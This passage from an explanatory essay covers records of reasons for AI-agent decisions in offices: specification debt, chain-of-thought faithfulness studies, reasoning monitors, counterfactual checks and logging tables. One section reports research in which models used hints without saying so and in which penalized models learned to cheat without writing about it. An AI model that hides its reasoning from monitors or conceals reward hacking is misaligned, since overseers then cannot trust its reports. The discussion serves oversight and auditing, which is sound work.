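Ten successes in a row is a good result for small, self-contained tasks, but the true failure rate could still be fairly high. Even with a failure rate of about 26 percent, there would be a 5 percent chance of passing all ten times. Di Santi also describes two larger problems. A newly generated program may lack the structural decisions that let the old one work with existing data, which he calls "regeneration amnesia." Technical debt may also be replaced by "specification debt," which occurs when a specification relies on outdated assumptions or its tests are too weak.

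None of the five letters stands for rationale either. The pricing specification gives brief reasons for some of its rules, such as using whole numbers to avoid rounding errors, but none for taking 5 percent off orders above a certain size. An agent could regenerate that discount correctly for forty years without the specification ever explaining it. Howard's payroll office would gain little from a specification that listed its overtime exception without the court order or labor agreement behind it. But Di Santi's proposal suits the preservation of reasons rather well in one respect. A specification is much shorter than the code, so adding reasons to it would take far less work, and people could realistically read the whole thing.

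### Is an agent's stated reason its real one?

Agents will explain any decision on request, and many write out their reasoning as they work. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far to trust such reasoning. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a professor favored a certain answer. When models switched to the hinted answer, evidently influenced by the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

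A model's later explanation of what it did can also be wrong because it learned to do the task and to explain it separately. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59 and found that it used two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

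A 2025 result from Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind is more encouraging. They found that when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, the model struggles to hide what it is doing from a monitor that reads that reasoning. A model can easily use a hint without mentioning it, but needs a lot of written reasoning to complete a six-hour programming task. However, OpenAI researchers found the same year that penalizing a model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing about it. All these models are old, and the figures for current ones may be quite different.

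An office can check an agent's stated reason by changing the fact it cites and running the case again. Suppose an agent flags a bank account as suspicious and says the reason is that the account is only 60 days old. Because a model's answers vary, staff run the file 20 times with that age and 20 times with the age changed to two years. If the agent flags the account 19 times in the first set and 18 in the second, the account's age made almost no difference, and the decision depends on something else in the file. If the counts are 19 and 2, the stated reason was important, though it may not have been the only one.

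In *Abductive Vibe Coding*, Murphy, Babikian and Chechik (2026) propose treating every explanation from an agent as a set of unproven claims. The agent must break the claim "this program is adequate" into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check. Software verifies the ones it can, and a person gets the rest as a checklist. The method is still in development. It addresses whether a program is adequate, which people can judge without knowing the agent's true motives.

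### Logs, explanations and authorized reasons

Murphy and colleagues illustrate their method with an AI-written program that flags accounts for possible money laundering. It adds 6 points if a client has dealt with a higher-risk country and 3 if the account is less than 90 days old. The program flags accounts with 8 or more points and sends others with 4 or more to a person for review. A 60-day-old account with one such transaction and nothing else in its file scores 9, so the program flags it. On day 90 its score drops to 6, and it only needs a review.

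Somebody who later asks why the program flagged this client could find several kinds of record:

| Record | What it might contain | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 6 points for a transfer, 3 for an account aged 60 days, total 9, flagged | What happened |
| Explanation | A new account offers little history for comparison | A plausible justification, which may not be what caused the decision |
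| Authorized reason | The head of compliance chose 90 days on a stated date, after reviewing past cases | Who decided on the rule, and on what grounds |

The program's output would supply the score and the explanation. In the published example, the model chose the 90-day limit, the points and the thresholds, so nobody wrote the authorized reason for them. The checklist leaves a person to confirm that such choices follow good practice in the field. Once a compliance officer confirms this and signs the result, the 90-day limit has an authorized reason, whatever led the model to propose it.

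An agent's decision log, like those in OpenAI's project, mixes these categories. An entry such as "chose to store dates as text for compatibility" is reliable evidence that the agent made the choice, weaker evidence of why, and no evidence that anyone responsible agreed. Teams could mark the entries that a person has approved. At OpenAI's pace of several changes per engineer per day, people could not review every entry, so they would have to focus on those that affect money, safety or customers' rights.

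### Recording office processes that agents run

The money-laundering program at least has fixed rules that anyone can read. If an office instead gave an agent each client's file and asked it to decide, no line of code would contain the rule. The outcome would depend on the agent's instructions (its prompt), the model, the documents it can consult and its permissions, and changing any of these could alter the process.

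Di Santi's list of what a researcher must keep to reproduce an experiment is a good starting point for such an office. It includes the specification, the prompts, the model and tool versions, the settings and the full results. An office also has to record who had authority over the agent:

| What to record | Question it helps answer later |
|---|---|
| Every version of the prompt, with the reason for each change | Did someone intend this behavior? |
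| The exact model version and settings | Did the behavior change because the supplier changed the model? |
| The documents and data the agent read for each case | Did the agent have the facts, or was its information out of date? |
| The agent's permissions, who granted them and why | Should it have been able to do this at all? |
| Each human override, with a reason | Where do people disagree with the agent? |

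A change of model version is easy to overlook because nobody in the office chooses to change the rules. Suppose a supplier withdraws an old model and its replacement flags more accounts over cash deposits, raising the share flagged from 2 to 5 percent even though the prompt hasn't changed. If the old model is no longer available, staff can't rerun old cases on it to see what changed. They would need to have saved a set of past cases with the old model's answers, and to have tried the new model on them before switching. Someone must still judge any differences this regression test finds.

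Overrides can record knowledge that staff might never write down otherwise. If employees clear 30 of 40 flagged restaurants and note that restaurants normally handle a lot of cash, the office can see that the instructions need correcting. If they only click "cleared," a later reader can't tell whether the rule was bad or the staff were careless. If there are no overrides at all, the agent may be right every time, or staff may have stopped checking. Managers can find out by adding a few cases with deliberately wrong decisions and counting how many the staff catch.

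An agent's permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do before anyone notices. If an agent can freeze an account itself, rather than only recommend it, a person has no time to object first. Offices tend to extend permissions after a period without trouble, so the record should include the evidence for each extension and who can withdraw it. Knight Capital's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

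The companies that make AI models have begun to give them reasons as well as rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around a few values, on the view that capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. An office can also include reasons in its own prompts. For example, adding "because the fraud check runs overnight" to the instruction "Hold payments above $10,000 for one day" lets the agent, or an employee who reads the prompt, notice that the hold may no longer be needed when the bank installs an instant check. The agent should then report this to the owner of the rule and keep holding the payments until that person decides.
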